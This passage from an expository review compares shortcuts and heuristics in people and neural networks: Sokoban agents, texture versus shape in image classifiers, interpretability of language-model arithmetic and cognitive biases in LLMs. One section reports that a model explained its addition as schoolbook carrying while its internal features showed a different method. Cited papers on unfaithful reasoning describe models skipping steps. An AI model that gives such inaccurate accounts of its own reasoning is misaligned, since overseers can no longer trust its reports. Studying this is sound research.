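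The agent learned to circle through reinforcement learning, without being programmed to do so or having human players to imitate. It gives up points in return for more serial computation time. It is less clear whether it circles for the right amount of time. Adding six still steps at the start raised the success rate by 4.7%, so the agent circles less than it would if solving levels were all that mattered. Stopping early could still be sensible, since each extra move loses points. Levels with longer solutions gained more from the extra time, but the gain did not correspond to how much work a standard search algorithm needed to solve a level.

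Later analyses explain why waiting helps. Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, made a network of the same type stay still for the first five steps of 1,000 games and found that its plan improved in every layer. Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, worked out much of the mechanism. The network stores its plan in grids of numbers that correspond to the squares of the board. In some grids, for example, a high number means that a box on that square will go right. The plan grows square by square, forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets, so a long route needs more passes through the network than a short one. When a path hits an obstacle, negative numbers spread back along it and erase its last few steps, which lets another path take over.

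The network also has its own shortcut. The weights for continuing a path straight are larger than those for turning, so its plans tend to turn only when they cannot go straight.

More time does not help if the network cannot maintain its plan. In the 2024 study, a version adapted to larger boards failed on zigzag levels of 16 by 16 squares or more, however long it waited. In the 2025 analysis, multiplying the weights that extend a plan by 1.4 stabilised longer paths, and the agent then solved a 40 by 40 level.

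## Shortcuts in deep networks and in human perception

The Sokoban agent gave up points to gain computing time. Large networks trained on photographs or text also pick up simple rules, but many of these rules save no computation. Machine-learning researchers call it shortcut learning when a trained network relies on a cue that works on its training data but fails when conditions change. For example, a network may recognise cows by the grass around them and then fail to recognise a cow on a beach.

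Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020), in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, use pictures of stars and moons to demonstrate the problem. In the training pictures, every star was at the top right or bottom left, and every moon was at the top left or bottom right. A small network learned to tell them apart and did well on new pictures with the same layout. When the researchers moved the objects, it did no better than guessing. The network could have sorted the training pictures in at least three ways: by shape, by position, or by the number of white pixels, since the moons were smaller. Nothing in the pictures indicated that the researchers wanted it to use shape.

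Developers usually test a network on a random sample of the data held back from training, and a network that relies on a shortcut can pass this test. One network seemed to detect pneumonia in X-rays, but had learned to recognise which hospital a scan came from, for instance by a metal token in the image. Since pneumonia was more common at some hospitals, the network predicted it fairly well until it received scans from new hospitals. Animals learn shortcuts too. Rats that seemed to tell colours apart in a maze were smelling the paint.

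### How training finds the easiest cue

Developers train these networks by gradient descent, which repeatedly changes each weight a little in the direction that lowers the error. The usual measure of error is −log p, where p is the probability that the network gives to the correct answer. Suppose a very simple network tells cows from camels by adding up two cues, the background and the animal's outline, and both are always right in training. Each step changes the weight of cue i in proportion to

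aᵢ · (1 − p)

where aᵢ is how strongly the cue registers in the input. If the weights start at zero, they grow in proportion to these strengths. A cue's influence on the answer is its weight times its strength, so influence grows with the square of strength. If the background registers three times as strongly as the outline, it ends up with nine times the influence, and the network will call a cow on sand a camel.

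The factor 1 − p explains why the network doesn't go on to learn the outline properly. It is 0.5 when the network performs at chance but 0.01 once the network assigns the right answer a probability of 99%, so the weights then change a fiftieth as fast.

A network can favor a cue that is easier to extract over one that is more reliable. Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, distinguish how well a feature predicts the training labels from how easily a network can extract it, and find that both affect which features a network uses. In the example, if the background is right only 90% of the time, the first training step still gives it about seven times the influence of the outline. Later steps reduce this imbalance only if the training data contain cases where the background is wrong, because those cases keep producing errors.

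The easiest cue also depends on the network's design. A convolutional network, the standard type for images until recently, applies the same small filters everywhere in a picture. Geirhos and colleagues note that this design would have prevented such a network from using position to tell the stars from the moons.

A shortcut of this kind is easy to learn but, unlike a resource-rational heuristic, doesn't save computation when it is used. Someone who uses take-the-best looks up fewer cues in every decision, but an image network performs the same multiplications whether it responds to the cow or to the grass around it. A resource-rational heuristic also suits the environment where the agent uses it, which may differ from the training data that a shortcut suits.

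### Texture and shape

The best-known comparison of perceptual shortcuts in people and networks comes from *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture* (Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues, 2018). The researchers used software that repaints one image with the surface patterns of another to make 1,280 pictures whose shape and texture conflicted, such as a cat with an elephant's skin. People saw each picture for 300 milliseconds, followed by a burst of visual noise to limit further processing, and then chose one of 16 categories. Across nine experiments, 97 people completed 48,560 trials. The researchers gave the same pictures to four convolutional networks trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs.

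Among answers that matched either cue, people's answers matched the shape 95.9% of the time and ResNet-50's did 22.1% of the time. The other three networks ranged from 17.2% to 42.9%.

The training data explained much of this. A network that could only see patches of 9 by 9 pixels had the right label among its top five guesses for 70% of ImageNet photographs, so local detail was often enough. The researchers then repainted every training photograph in the style of a random painting, which made texture useless as a cue, and the patch network's score dropped to 10%. A ResNet-50 trained on the repainted pictures went by shape 81% of the time and coped better with most kinds of image distortion. But texture was useful on ordinary photographs, of which this network labelled only 60% correctly, compared with 76% for the standard version.

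In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025) argue that the conflicting pictures favoured this result. The texture often included colour and bits of outline, and it covered the background as well as the object. People also answered by clicking on icons of each object's silhouette, which may have made them more likely to choose by shape.

Burgert and colleagues instead weakened one feature at a time and measured how much accuracy remained. They disrupted overall shape by cutting pictures into a 3 by 3 grid and shuffling the pieces, and local shape by doing the same with a 6 by 6 grid. They smoothed away texture with a filter and removed colour by converting the pictures to greyscale. Twenty people and 12 networks classified the pictures. The table shows accuracy as a percentage of each person's or network's accuracy on the original pictures.

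| | Overall shape disrupted | Local shape disrupted | Texture smoothed | Colour removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 96.5% | 76.3% | 97.9% | 99.9% |
| ResNet-50, basic training | 83.2% | 27.6% | 79.5% | 92.4% |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 94.3% | 61.8% | 86.7% | 94.8% |
| CLIP, trained to match images with captions | 95.9% | 75.8% | 94.9% | 98.4% |

The basic network depended most on local shape, such as the outline of an ear or a wheel. This fits with *Deep convolutional networks do not classify based on global object shape*, in which Baker, Lu and colleagues (2018) concluded that networks encode short stretches of edge but not how they fit together. The title of Burgert and colleagues' paper is still a little too strong, because the network depended on texture more than people did. Smoothing away texture removed about 20% of the basic network's accuracy and only 2% of people's.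 Shuffling also creates artificial edges between the pieces, which may lower a network's accuracy for reasons unrelated to shape.

The same researchers trained the same type of network on other kinds of image. Networks for satellite pictures depended more on texture, and networks for medical images depended more on colour. Texture is a sensible cue in satellite pictures because fields and housing estates look like textures from above.

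Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*, criticise the usual shape-bias score because it is a ratio, so a network that recognises 8% of shapes and 2% of textures gets the same score as one that recognises 80% and 20%. Using cleaner pictures that showed only a shape or only a texture, they measured the standard ResNet-50's preference for texture at 0.49, where 0.5 means no preference, compared with 0.77 on the older pictures. The exact figure depends on which shapes and textures they chose. They also found that more accurate networks tended to make better use of both cues. Two newer model families, OpenCLIP and DINOv2, preferred shape.

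### Agreement on errors, and the limits of the eye

Two viewers can both prefer shape and still find different pictures difficult. Researchers measure this with error consistency, which compares how often two viewers are both right or both wrong with how often that would happen by chance:

(observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

For example, two viewers who are each right 72% of the time will agree on about 60% of pictures by chance. If they actually agree on 77%, their score is about 0.43, the average for pairs of people in Wolff, Klein and colleagues (2026), *Low-Pass Filtering Improves Behavioral Alignment of Vision Models*. The table gives the paper's results for a test with many kinds of distorted pictures.

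| | Shape bias | Error consistency with people | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 0.96 | 0.43 | 72% |
| ViT-22B, a very large image transformer | 0.87 | 0.26 | 80% |
| OpenCLIP | 0.60 | 0.28 | 78% |
| Imagen, an image generator used as a classifier | 0.99 | 0.31 | 71% |
| OpenCLIP with blurred pictures | 0.96 | 0.37 | 72% |

Imagen relied on shape slightly more than people did, yet its errors were only slightly more like theirs than OpenCLIP's were. Some researchers thought that learning to generate images had made Imagen more human-like. Wolff and colleagues noticed that it also shrinks every picture to 64 by 64 pixels, which removes fine detail. When they blurred the pictures for OpenCLIP, without retraining it, OpenCLIP's shape bias rose from 0.60 to 0.96 and it overtook Imagen on error consistency with people.

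This result is good evidence that a limit of human vision accounts for part of the difference. Participants saw each picture for 200 milliseconds, too short a time for the eye and early visual system to pass on much fine detail. Wolff and colleagues chose the amount of blur that gave the best match, which could have exaggerated the match. But a filter based on earlier measurements of human contrast sensitivity did almost as well, with an error consistency of 0.365.

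In everyday life, people also see fine detail only near the centre of their gaze. They have to move their eyes to inspect the texture of an object off to one side, but they can often see its rough outline without doing so. A network receives every pixel at once, so texture takes no extra time. According to the resource-rational equation, a person should therefore rely on shape and a network should use a mixture of cues. The limit on sharp vision probably mattered little in the test itself, because the pictures were only three degrees wide, about the width of two fingers at arm's length.

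Blur during training can have a similar effect. *Adopting a human developmental visual diet yields robust, shape-based AI vision* (2025) describes training networks on images in an order modelled on how human sight develops, beginning with poor vision. It reports that one version had a shape bias of 0.70 and was two percentage points more accurate than the baseline, while another had a shape bias of 0.83 but was 4.3 points less accurate than the baseline. Restricting the input can therefore produce a preference for shape even when the network is no smaller.

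### The same task with a planted cue

People bring years of experience to a picture of a cat, so a fairer comparison uses objects that nobody has seen before. Malhotra, Dujmović and Bowers (2022), in *Feature blindness*, taught people and a ResNet-50 to sort invented figures into five categories. Each figure was made of coloured patches arranged in segments. Both its overall shape and a planted cue indicated the category. Depending on the version, the cue was the place of one coloured patch, the colour of one segment, the average size of the patches or the colour of the whole figure. Each version had 25 participants.

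In the most informative condition, shape was present in only 80% of the training figures, while the planted cue was always present. The network relied almost entirely on the planted cue, but people kept using shape. On test figures with only the planted cue, people scored between 18% and 24% when that cue was patch location, segment colour or patch size, close to the 20% expected from guessing. However, 18 of the 25 people did use the planted cue when it was the colour of the whole figure.

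Even after earlier training on repainted photographs, the network still relied on the planted cue when that cue was the more reliable one, including when 49 of its 50 layers were frozen. People continued to prefer shape in an environment that no longer rewarded it, whereas the network's preference changed with the new data.

When Malhotra and colleagues removed shape altogether, people learned the colour of the whole figure almost perfectly (98.7%) but still scored at chance for segment colour and patch place, so a lifelong habit of relying on shape probably doesn't fully explain the human result. The network learned all four cues. New participants still failed on the same two cues when the researchers told them which cue to use, showed each figure for three seconds instead of one and offered a larger bonus. To use segment colour, a person has to check five segments and remember which colours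 go with which categories, so limited working memory is a plausible explanation. The groups in the last experiment had only ten people each, and more practice might have helped.

The people in these experiments used a less reliable cue because it was easier, while the network used the more reliable one. A network's "shortcut" may just be a cue that people find hard to use.

People can also miss a cue that would save them effort. In *Abrupt and spontaneous strategy switches emerge in simple regularised neural networks* (Löwe, Touzo and colleagues, 2024), 99 people judged which way a cloud of dots was moving. On the hardest trials they were right only 60% to 63% of the time. Partway through, unannounced, the colour of the dots began to match the right answer. About half of the participants (49) abruptly began scoring much higher.

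Ninety-nine very small networks behaved similarly: some improved suddenly after a delay, and others showed no sudden improvement. Each input passed through an adjustable gate, and training penalised open gates. While colour was useless, the penalty held the colour gate nearly shut, which also slowed learning about colour once it became useful. Random noise in training eventually opened the gate in some networks, and learning then sped up. An agent may therefore keep using a slower strategy because its earlier learning suppressed the faster one.

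### Surface cues in language models

Language models can rely on more cues, including incidental features of wording and layout. *Spurious Tool Use* (2026) describes agents trained by reinforcement learning to answer factual questions, where a web search helps, and mathematics problems, where it usually doesn't. The researchers attached a meaningless tag, such as "WEB_INDEX_742", to factual questions in training. When they later added the tag to mathematics problems, the measure of needless searches rose by 19.9 points on one set of problems and 39.2 on another.

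Mathematics problems in training carried a similar tag for program code, but it hardly affected how often the agents ran code on factual questions. One possible reason is that accuracy on factual questions rose steadily during training while accuracy on mathematics stayed flat. Training was strengthening the habit of searching, so a cue that came with searching became stronger too. The resulting shortcut made the agents do more work, since every needless search takes time.

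Written reasoning can also contain such cues. The experiments in *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain* (2026) planted them in the reasoning used to train models. In one case, whether the final answer appeared at an odd or even position in the text matched what the answer was. When the researchers broke this link, models that could see the whole text usually followed the cue to a wrong answer, while a model that saw only the part of the problem it was working on stayed accurate. This shows how a narrow view can keep a learner from picking up a misleading cue, as limited memory may have done for people in the experiments with invented figures. It does not show that the model resists shortcuts in general, because the researchers had deliberately hidden the cue from it.

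Other shortcuts do skip computation. In *How Does Unfaithful Reasoning Emerge from Autoregressive Training?* (2026), models trained on artificial arithmetic problems left out an intermediate step more often when one of the numbers made the answer easy to predict. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2026) collects similar cases, including an arithmetic shortcut that researchers found by inspecting a model's circuits. Skipping a step saves tokens, so these shortcuts could be resource-rational if the answers are right often enough.

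### Whether network shortcuts are resource-rational

One can defend the other shortcuts as resource-rational by counting the resources needed to learn a rule instead of those needed to run it. Training uses data, time and electricity, and a rule that quickly lowers the error saves all three. In one version of the equation, a heuristic's value also depends on the environment as the agent has experienced it. A network that has only seen cows on grass has no evidence against using grass to recognise them. In their 2020 review, Geirhos and colleagues compare shortcut learning to a principle of least effort in linguistics, which describes how speakers shorten "airplane" to "plane". They also note that gradient descent favours simple functions, which makes it somewhat like the description-length penalty that led small networks to take-the-best.

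The trouble with this defence is that gradient descent follows whichever direction lowers the error, without weighing the benefit of a better rule against the cost of finding it. The developers decide when to stop, and they have good reason to keep going because they can copy the finished network. If another $1 million of training improves a network that will classify a billion images, it adds a tenth of a cent per image. If each mistake costs a dollar, the training is worthwhile when it prevents more than one mistake per thousand images.

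The same hardware can often run a better program. When Burgert and colleagues disrupted local shape, ResNet-50 kept 62% of its accuracy after modern training but only 28% after basic training, although both versions have the same number of weights. The basic version's dependence on local shape therefore came from its training, not from a shortage of memory or layers. Under bounded optimality, the basic version would be the best program only if its users never needed the extra robustness.

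A network that relies on a shortcut could be the best one for some users to buy. For example, a camera above a conveyor belt may see the same few parts in the same positions for years. If a network can identify the parts accurately by position, a small company that would have to pay for the extra training needed to recognize shapes could be better off without it.

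## What inspection shows about how models do arithmetic

Most of the studies of image networks inferred a network's strategy from its answers. Arithmetic allows a more direct check, because researchers can look inside a language model while it adds two numbers and compare what they find with the method people learn at school. They know every intermediate value in that method, such as the digit to carry.

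In the schoolbook method, a person adding 36 and 59 starts with the ones, gets 15, writes down the 5 and carries the 1. They then add 3, 5 and the carried 1 to get 9. Each column has to wait for the carry from the one before, but the person deals with only a few single digits at a time, which suits a working memory of about four items. (People have other methods too, such as adding 60 and taking away 1.)

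### Finding the parts that cause an answer

Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024), in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, used a method called activation patching, which copies part of one computation into another:

1. Run the model on "21 + 17 =" and record the numbers that each part of the network computes.
2. Run it on "226 − 68 =", but replace one part's numbers with the recorded ones.
3. Measure how far the model's probabilities move from 158, the right answer, towards 38, the answer to the other problem.

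If the probabilities change a lot, that part helps cause the answer. In a related method, ablation, researchers switch a part off and check whether the answer changes. Probing gives weaker evidence. Researchers train a simple classifier to recover a value, such as the carry, from the network's internal numbers. If the classifier succeeds, the information is present, but the network may not use it.

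In Llama 3 8B, a model with 8 billion weights, a few attention components copied the two numbers and the operator to the position of the equals sign. The later layers worked out the answer there. About 200 neurons in each of these layers, or 1.5% of them, were enough to get most answers right. (A neuron here is one of the many numbers that a layer computes in parallel.)

### Adding 36 and 59

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, traced this sum through Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model that Anthropic released in 2024. They considered neurons hard to interpret because one neuron can respond to several unrelated things. So they trained a second network to imitate the model's computations using 30 million "features", many of which correspond to one recognisable idea. They then mapped which features influenced which others, and checked the result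 by suppressing or swapping features in the original model.

The model computed the sum along two paths at once. On one, features for a number near 36 and a number near 60 activated a feature for a sum near 92. On the other, features for a number ending in 6 and a number ending in 9 activated a feature for a sum ending in 5. Later features combined the two results to give 95.

This works because only one number between 88 and 97 ends in 5. As long as the rough estimate is off by less than 5, the last digit determines the answer, and the model needs no separate step for carrying the 1. The last-digit path resembles the table of one-digit sums that many people know by heart, but the rough path has no counterpart in the method taught in school.

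The last-digit feature was also active in text that did not look like arithmetic. In a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, for example, the model had to predict the year of publication, which is 1959 + 36 = 1995. When Lindsey and colleagues replaced the feature for 6 + 9 with the one for 9 + 9, the prediction changed to 1998. This is good evidence that the feature does what its label suggests. However, the method gave the researchers a satisfying explanation for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

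### How the model describes its method

When the researchers asked the model how it got 95, it replied that it had added the ones, carried the 1 and added the tens. But the features that produced 95 were the same as before, with one path for the size of the sum and another for its last digit.

Lindsey and colleagues attribute the mismatch to how the model learned each skill. It learned to explain sums by imitating explanations in its training text, so its explanation resembles a person's. Its method of adding emerged as training adjusted the weights to make correct answers more likely, rather than directly from imitation. Anyone who relied on the explanation would have concluded that the model adds as people do, so a model's own account is poor evidence about which shortcuts it uses.

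### Narrow rules and circles

Nikankin and colleagues found that four models, the largest with 70 billion weights, do arithmetic by combining many narrow rules. One neuron, for example, responds to subtractions whose answer lies between 150 and 180, and makes all the numbers in that range more likely. Others respond when the first number is even, or when the answer leaves a certain remainder after division. No single rule gives the answer, but more rules support the correct number than any other.

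The researchers sorted 91% of the most important neurons into types, each with its own rule. On problems where a type's rule applied, switching off that type lowered accuracy from about 95% by an average of 29 percentage points. The rules appeared early in training and developed gradually, with no sign that they had replaced a more systematic method.

Each rule is a heuristic, and together the rules let the network avoid a chain of serial steps. But they save no computation, because the network runs all its neurons for every sum.

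Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, found a pattern in how three models represent the numbers themselves. Each number has a position on several circles, as well as on a line that represents its size. On a circle with period T, the number n sits at an angle of 360° × n/T, so numbers that differ by T share a position. Adding two numbers then amounts to adding their angles, like moving the hand of a clock. For 36 + 59, the angles are:

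| Period | 36 | 59 | Sum, less any full turns | What it implies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0° | 180° | 180° | The answer is odd |
| 5 | 72° | 288° | 0° | It is a multiple of 5 |
| 10 | 216° | 324° | 180° | It ends in 5 |
| 100 | 129.6° | 212.4° | 342° | It is 95 |

The last circle would be enough if the angles were exact. But neighbouring numbers are only 3.6° apart on it, so a small error could turn 95 into 94 or 96. On the circle with period 2, neighbours are on opposite sides, which makes them easy to tell apart.

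To test whether the models use these positions, Kantamneni and Tegmark replaced a number's internal representation with one built only from the circles and the line. At GPT-J's best layer, the replacement had about 86% of the effect of patching in the original representation. They could not isolate the operation that adds the angles.

*Arithmetic in the Wild* (Feucht, Haklay and colleagues, 2026) identifies 28 neurons in a single layer of Llama-3.1-8B that fall into groups, with each group computing the sum on one circle. Switching these neurons off cut accuracy on addition from 95% to 24%, while switching off all the other neurons of this type in that layer cut it only to 86%. The 28 neurons also connect the circles with the narrow rules. For example, a neuron that responds to every tenth sum follows a narrow rule, and its group fixes the sum's position on the circle with period 10.

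The model uses the same neurons for questions about months, weekdays and hours. When asked what month comes six months after August, it first computes 6 + 8 = 14 and then converts 14 to February. When Feucht and colleagues copied the intermediate result into an ordinary addition problem, the model tended to answer 14. Using one adding mechanism for several tasks saves storage but requires an extra conversion, which sometimes fails. For "twenty months after October", the model could compute 30 and still name the wrong month.

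### Estimating the carry

Longer sums make the carry harder to avoid. *The Shape of Addition* (Wen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) studied Qwen3-4B as it added three ten-digit numbers. The model uses one token per digit and writes the answer from left to right, so it has to allow for a carry before it reaches the column that produces it.

Wen and colleagues propose that the model estimates how close the digits to the right come to producing a carry. Take 123 + 392 + 136. The tens column adds up to 14 and the ones column to 11, so their contribution to the hundreds column is

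14/10 + 11/100 = 1.51

The carry is the whole-number part, 1. If the model's estimate of 1.51 is slightly off, it still rounds down to 1. But if the true value is 1.02, underestimating it by 0.03 gives a carry of 0 and makes the hundreds digit one too low.

As this predicts, the model made most of its off-by-one errors when the value was close to a whole number. The errors fitted random noise with a standard deviation of about 0.05, which would produce the wrong carry about a third of the time at 1.02 and almost never at 1.51. A person who carries column by column has no obvious reason to make more mistakes at 1.02 than at 1.51, since the carry is 1 in both cases. The pattern of errors could therefore help distinguish the two methods, although the study did not test people.

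Wen and colleagues also changed the model's answers by pushing its internal state in the direction of a larger carry. However, they intervened in the last layer and took the direction from the difference between states that produce a 4 and states that produce a 5. The push might simply have made a 5 more likely, which makes this weaker evidence.

To correct errors, they used probes to read the column's own sum and the carry from the model's internal state, then worked out the digit from these. The carry was the main source of error, since replacing the probe's carry with the true one raised accuracy from 86.7% to 96.0%, while doing the same for the column sum raised it only to 90.5%.

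### Cheap parallel computation or training data

These methods are roughly what one would expect from the resources available. Someone who can handle only a few digits at a time has to work through the columns in order. A transformer runs all its neurons anyway, so using more of them for addition takes no extra time, and training does little to favour a compact procedure with a carry. Engineers have deliberately made a similar choice in many processors, which use extra circuitry to work out carries in parallel because waiting for each column would take longer.

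The limit on serial steps cannot fully explain how models do short sums. Carrying takes two or three dependent steps for two-digit numbers, and Llama-3.1-8B has 32 layers, yet it combines the numbers largely in one of them. It seems to have enough layers for the schoolbook method without using it. A shortage of serial steps more plausibly explains the rough carry estimate in ten-digit sums, where one carry can set off a long chain of others.

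The rival explanation is that the methods come from the training data alone. Text contains many sums with the answer right after the equals sign, and training rewards any patterns that predict it, much as it rewards an image network for recognising cows by the grass. The circles may also come from the data. Before training any model, Fu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Convergent Evolution*, counted how often each number appears in a large body of text and found patterns that repeat every 2, 5 and 10 numbers. A likely reason is that people favour round numbers.

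Fu and colleagues then trained different networks on the same text and tested whether a simple classifier could recover a number's last digit from its representation. On a scale where 0 is chance and 100 is perfect, a transformer scored 85 and an older type of recurrent network scored close to 0. When they shuffled numbers between texts so that the numbers no longer matched the surrounding words, the transformer's score fell to 29. Both the data and the network's design therefore mattered. But the difference between designs does not support the resource-rational explanation, because newer recurrent networks did nearly as well as the transformer, and the older type improved once the researchers added connections that let information skip layers.

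Transformers developed usable patterns with periods of 2, 5 and 10 even when trained only on computer-generated sums of up to nine digits, with no human writing. Their tokens held three digits each, so the model had to work out each three-digit block of the answer as a remainder after division by 1,000. When every number fitted into one token, no consistent pattern emerged. With sums written in base 15, the periods were 3, 5 and 15. So the number system determines which periods appear, and how numbers are split into tokens affects whether consistent patterns appear at all.

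### Writing the carry down

If models do not carry because parallel computation takes few resources, they might carry when writing out their work lets them take more serial steps. *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (Dalton, 2026) tested versions of Olmo-3-7B from three stages of training on sums of two to six digits. Only the final version, which had been through reinforcement learning, was significantly more accurate when it wrote out its steps, by 6.2 percentage points. Its written steps also helped the two earlier versions more than their own steps did.

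Dalton then blocked the final version's access to parts of what it had written. Blocking the line that used a carry made no more difference than blocking a random line, perhaps because the line before it usually stated the carry too. Blocking both lines changed the relevant digit more often than blocking a random pair, but it also disturbed other digits, so the effect was not limited to the carry. Still, the written steps helped produce the model's answer, unlike the explanation Claude gave afterwards.

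Probes could also read the carry from inside the network, about equally well before and after reinforcement learning. Yet when Dalton patched in the internal state from a sum with the opposite carry, the model never gave the predicted answer in 64 attempts. Writing the carry down may give the model a more dependable copy. *Opening the Black Box* (2026), a survey of research on multi-step reasoning, also describes written steps as an external memory. But it reports that models could solve complex problems after writing only meaningless dots. Dots cannot store a carry, so some of the benefit of writing steps may come from the extra computation.

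Training data could also explain the written carries, since textbooks and websites contain many worked sums. A cleaner test would be to train networks on computer-generated sums without worked steps, give some of them more layers or let them run the same layers repeatedly, and check whether those networks learn to carry digit by digit.

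## Human-like biases in language models: imitation or computational cost

Language models make some of the same mistakes of judgment as people, such as letting an irrelevant number influence an estimate. One of the two main explanations is that models learned these biases by imitating text written by biased people. The other is that the biases result from computational limits like those people face. Only the second explanation would make the biases evidence that machines arrive at human shortcuts for resource-rational reasons.

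### What each account predicts

Similar errors in people and models are not enough alone to show which account is right, because both accounts predict them. *Reasoning as Pattern Matching* (2026) compares people and models on everyday problems about cause and effect, where changing one word changes the right answer, and finds that they make similar errors. In 15 of 22 combinations of topic and question format, the answers of one small model, Gemma-4-12b, matched individual people's answers as closely as those people's answers matched one another.

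If language models imitate human biases, those biases should change with the training text. Extra computation need not reduce them, since a model can use it to write a longer version of the same poor reasoning. If the biases instead come from limited computation, they should shrink when more computation is available and grow when less is.

Both predictions need some qualification. The training text includes statistics textbooks, so a model that reasons carefully may also be imitating. Extra computation helps only if it can lead to a better answer. A model can calculate how likely a patient is to be ill, but it can't work out how much an imaginary company should spend on testing equipment, however long it reasons.

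A third possibility is that biases come from a model's architecture or training objective. The theorems in *Bias by Necessity* were meant to prove this for primacy and anchoring. *Embers of Autoregression* (2023) traces models' behaviour to the training task, the training text and the architecture. A model trained to predict the next token (autoregression) may favour common phrases even when a question has one exact answer, as when it decodes a message in which every letter has been shifted 13 places along the alphabet.

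Suppose a model's rough decoding supports the right sentence four times as strongly as a similar but wrong one, and the wrong sentence is ten times as common in ordinary text. The combined odds are 10 to 4 for the wrong sentence, so the model is right only 29% of the time. If more computation raised the support for the right sentence to 100 times that for the wrong one, the model would be right 91% of the time. More computation can therefore reduce an error even when the error comes from the training objective. This would fit the results of *When a language model is optimized for reasoning* (2024), a follow-up study of OpenAI's first reasoning model, o1. On many of the tests, o1 did much better than earlier models but still showed the same qualitative patterns.

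### From GPT-3 to GPT-4

In 2023 Marcel Binz and Eric Schulz gave GPT-3 classic problems from psychology and found that it made several human-like errors. One was the conjunction fallacy, which is judging two things together to be more probable than one of them alone. In the best-known example, people read that Linda is outspoken, studied philosophy and cares deeply about discrimination. Many say she is more likely to be a bank teller active in the feminist movement than a bank teller, although every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. Later that year, Hagendorff, Fabi and Kosinski reported that intuitive errors common in earlier models had largely disappeared in ChatGPT.

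More capable models did not improve on every kind of question. Bini, Cong and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Economics of AI*, put 16 classic questions to 12 models of the GPT-4 era and their predecessors, 100 times each. Ten questions concerned beliefs, such as the probability of an event, and six concerned preferences. One preference question compares two situations:

- You receive $1,000, then choose between a sure $500 and an even chance of another $1,000.
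- You receive $2,000, then choose between a sure loss of $500 and an even chance of losing $1,000.

In both situations, the choice is between ending up with $1,500 for certain and an even chance of $1,000 or $2,000. Most people take the sure amount in the first situation and gamble in the second. This is a framing effect, in which people choose differently depending on whether the same outcomes are described as gains or as losses.

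On beliefs, larger and newer models were more rational. Gemini 1.5 Pro mostly gave the right answer to all ten questions, the smaller Gemini 1.5 Flash to five and the older Gemini 1.0 Pro to two. On preferences, larger and newer models were less rational. Claude 3 Opus mostly gave the typical human answer to four of the six questions, the smaller Claude 3 Haiku to three and the older Claude 2 to one.

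If computational cost alone explained the biases, we would expect newer models to improve on both beliefs and preferences. Bini and colleagues conjecture that greater computing capacity and more data improved the models' beliefs, while fine-tuning on human feedback moved their preferences closer to those of the people who gave it. Comparing newer models with older ones cannot test this conjecture, because they differ in training text, size and fine-tuning all at once.

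### Anchoring and framing with more reasoning

A better test varies the amount of reasoning while the questions stay the same. Kraishan (2026), in *The Long Road to the Same Answer*, did this with seven models from four families and 30 management scenarios covering six biases. Each scenario had a neutral version and one designed to trigger a bias. In the benchmark that supplied the scenarios, for example, a manager decides how much testing equipment to devote to a new procedure, and the anchoring version first asks whether the manager intends to allocate more than 74%. The score for each scenario is

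s = k · (average answer with the trigger − average answer without it) / (n − 1)

where n is the number of options on the answer scale and k is 1 or −1, chosen so that a positive score means a shift in the human direction.

Reasoning did not reliably reduce bias. The average bias score, ignoring direction, was 0.03 higher with reasoning than in matched models or settings without it, a difference that could easily be chance. Anchoring was the only bias that was reliably in the same direction as in humans. Its score was positive in all seven models and averaged 0.16, which corresponds to a shift of 1.6 options on an 11-point scale.

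These results fit the imitation account, but the test of the computational cost account was weak. Claude Haiku 4.5 averaged at most 620 reasoning tokens, even when allowed 8,192. GPT-5.1 used about 117 at every setting above zero. DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3 did not follow the limits and used more than 1,000 even when instructed not to reason. The scenarios also have no correct answer that a model could find by reasoning longer. Asking whether a manager intends to allocate more than 74% suggests that 74% is a plausible amount, and a model with no other information could reasonably base its answer on that figure.

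Reasoning helps much more in games where the evidence determines the best answer. *Reasoning under uncertainty in humans and language models* (2026) measures inference loss, which is how far a player's success rate falls below that of a player who always picks the most probable answer given the evidence.

| Player | Base setting | Extended reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.156 | 0.019 |
| GPT-5 mini | 0.114 | 0.012 |
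| gpt-oss-120b | 0.088 | 0.025 |
| People (46 participants) | 0.058 | |

GPT-5's loss fell from nearly three times the human figure to a third of it between two settings of the same model, so a difference in training text cannot easily explain the change. But any error caused by too little calculation would shrink in this way, whether or not people also make it. *CogBias* (2026) cites earlier work in which writing out steps reduced models' errors about probability but did not eliminate them.

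The evidence on anchoring is more mixed. *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments* (Jhang, 2026) cites two 2025 studies that found less anchoring in reasoning models, one of them in price negotiations. A 2026 study found that anchors still influenced stronger GPT models when they were told to reason step by step or to ignore the anchor.

Jhang's own experiment used questions with known answers. The anchors were one and a half times the true value and the true value divided by one and a half, and the prompt described them as coming from an unrelated random-number generator. The anchoring index compares the gap between the two estimates with the gap between the anchors:

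[ln(estimate after high anchor) − ln(estimate after low anchor)] / [ln(high anchor) − ln(low anchor)]

If the true value is 100, the anchors are 150 and about 67, so the high anchor is 2.25 times the low one. Qwen3-8B, a small model running without reasoning, had an index of 0.95. Its higher estimate was typically about 2.15 times its lower one, so it was almost repeating the random anchor. The reasoning model gpt-oss-120b had an index of 0.04, so its estimates were only about 3% apart. GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5 also had low indexes.

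Factual recall could explain much of this difference. In preliminary tests, GPT-6.1 Sol and Gemini 3.8 Flash could recall many of the answers, and a model that can recall a fact does not need to adjust from an anchor. When the prompt asked for five weighted estimates instead of one, Qwen3-8B's index fell to 0.34 but gpt-oss-120b's rose to 0.20, so writing more did not consistently help.

### The conjunction fallacy in familiar and unfamiliar problems

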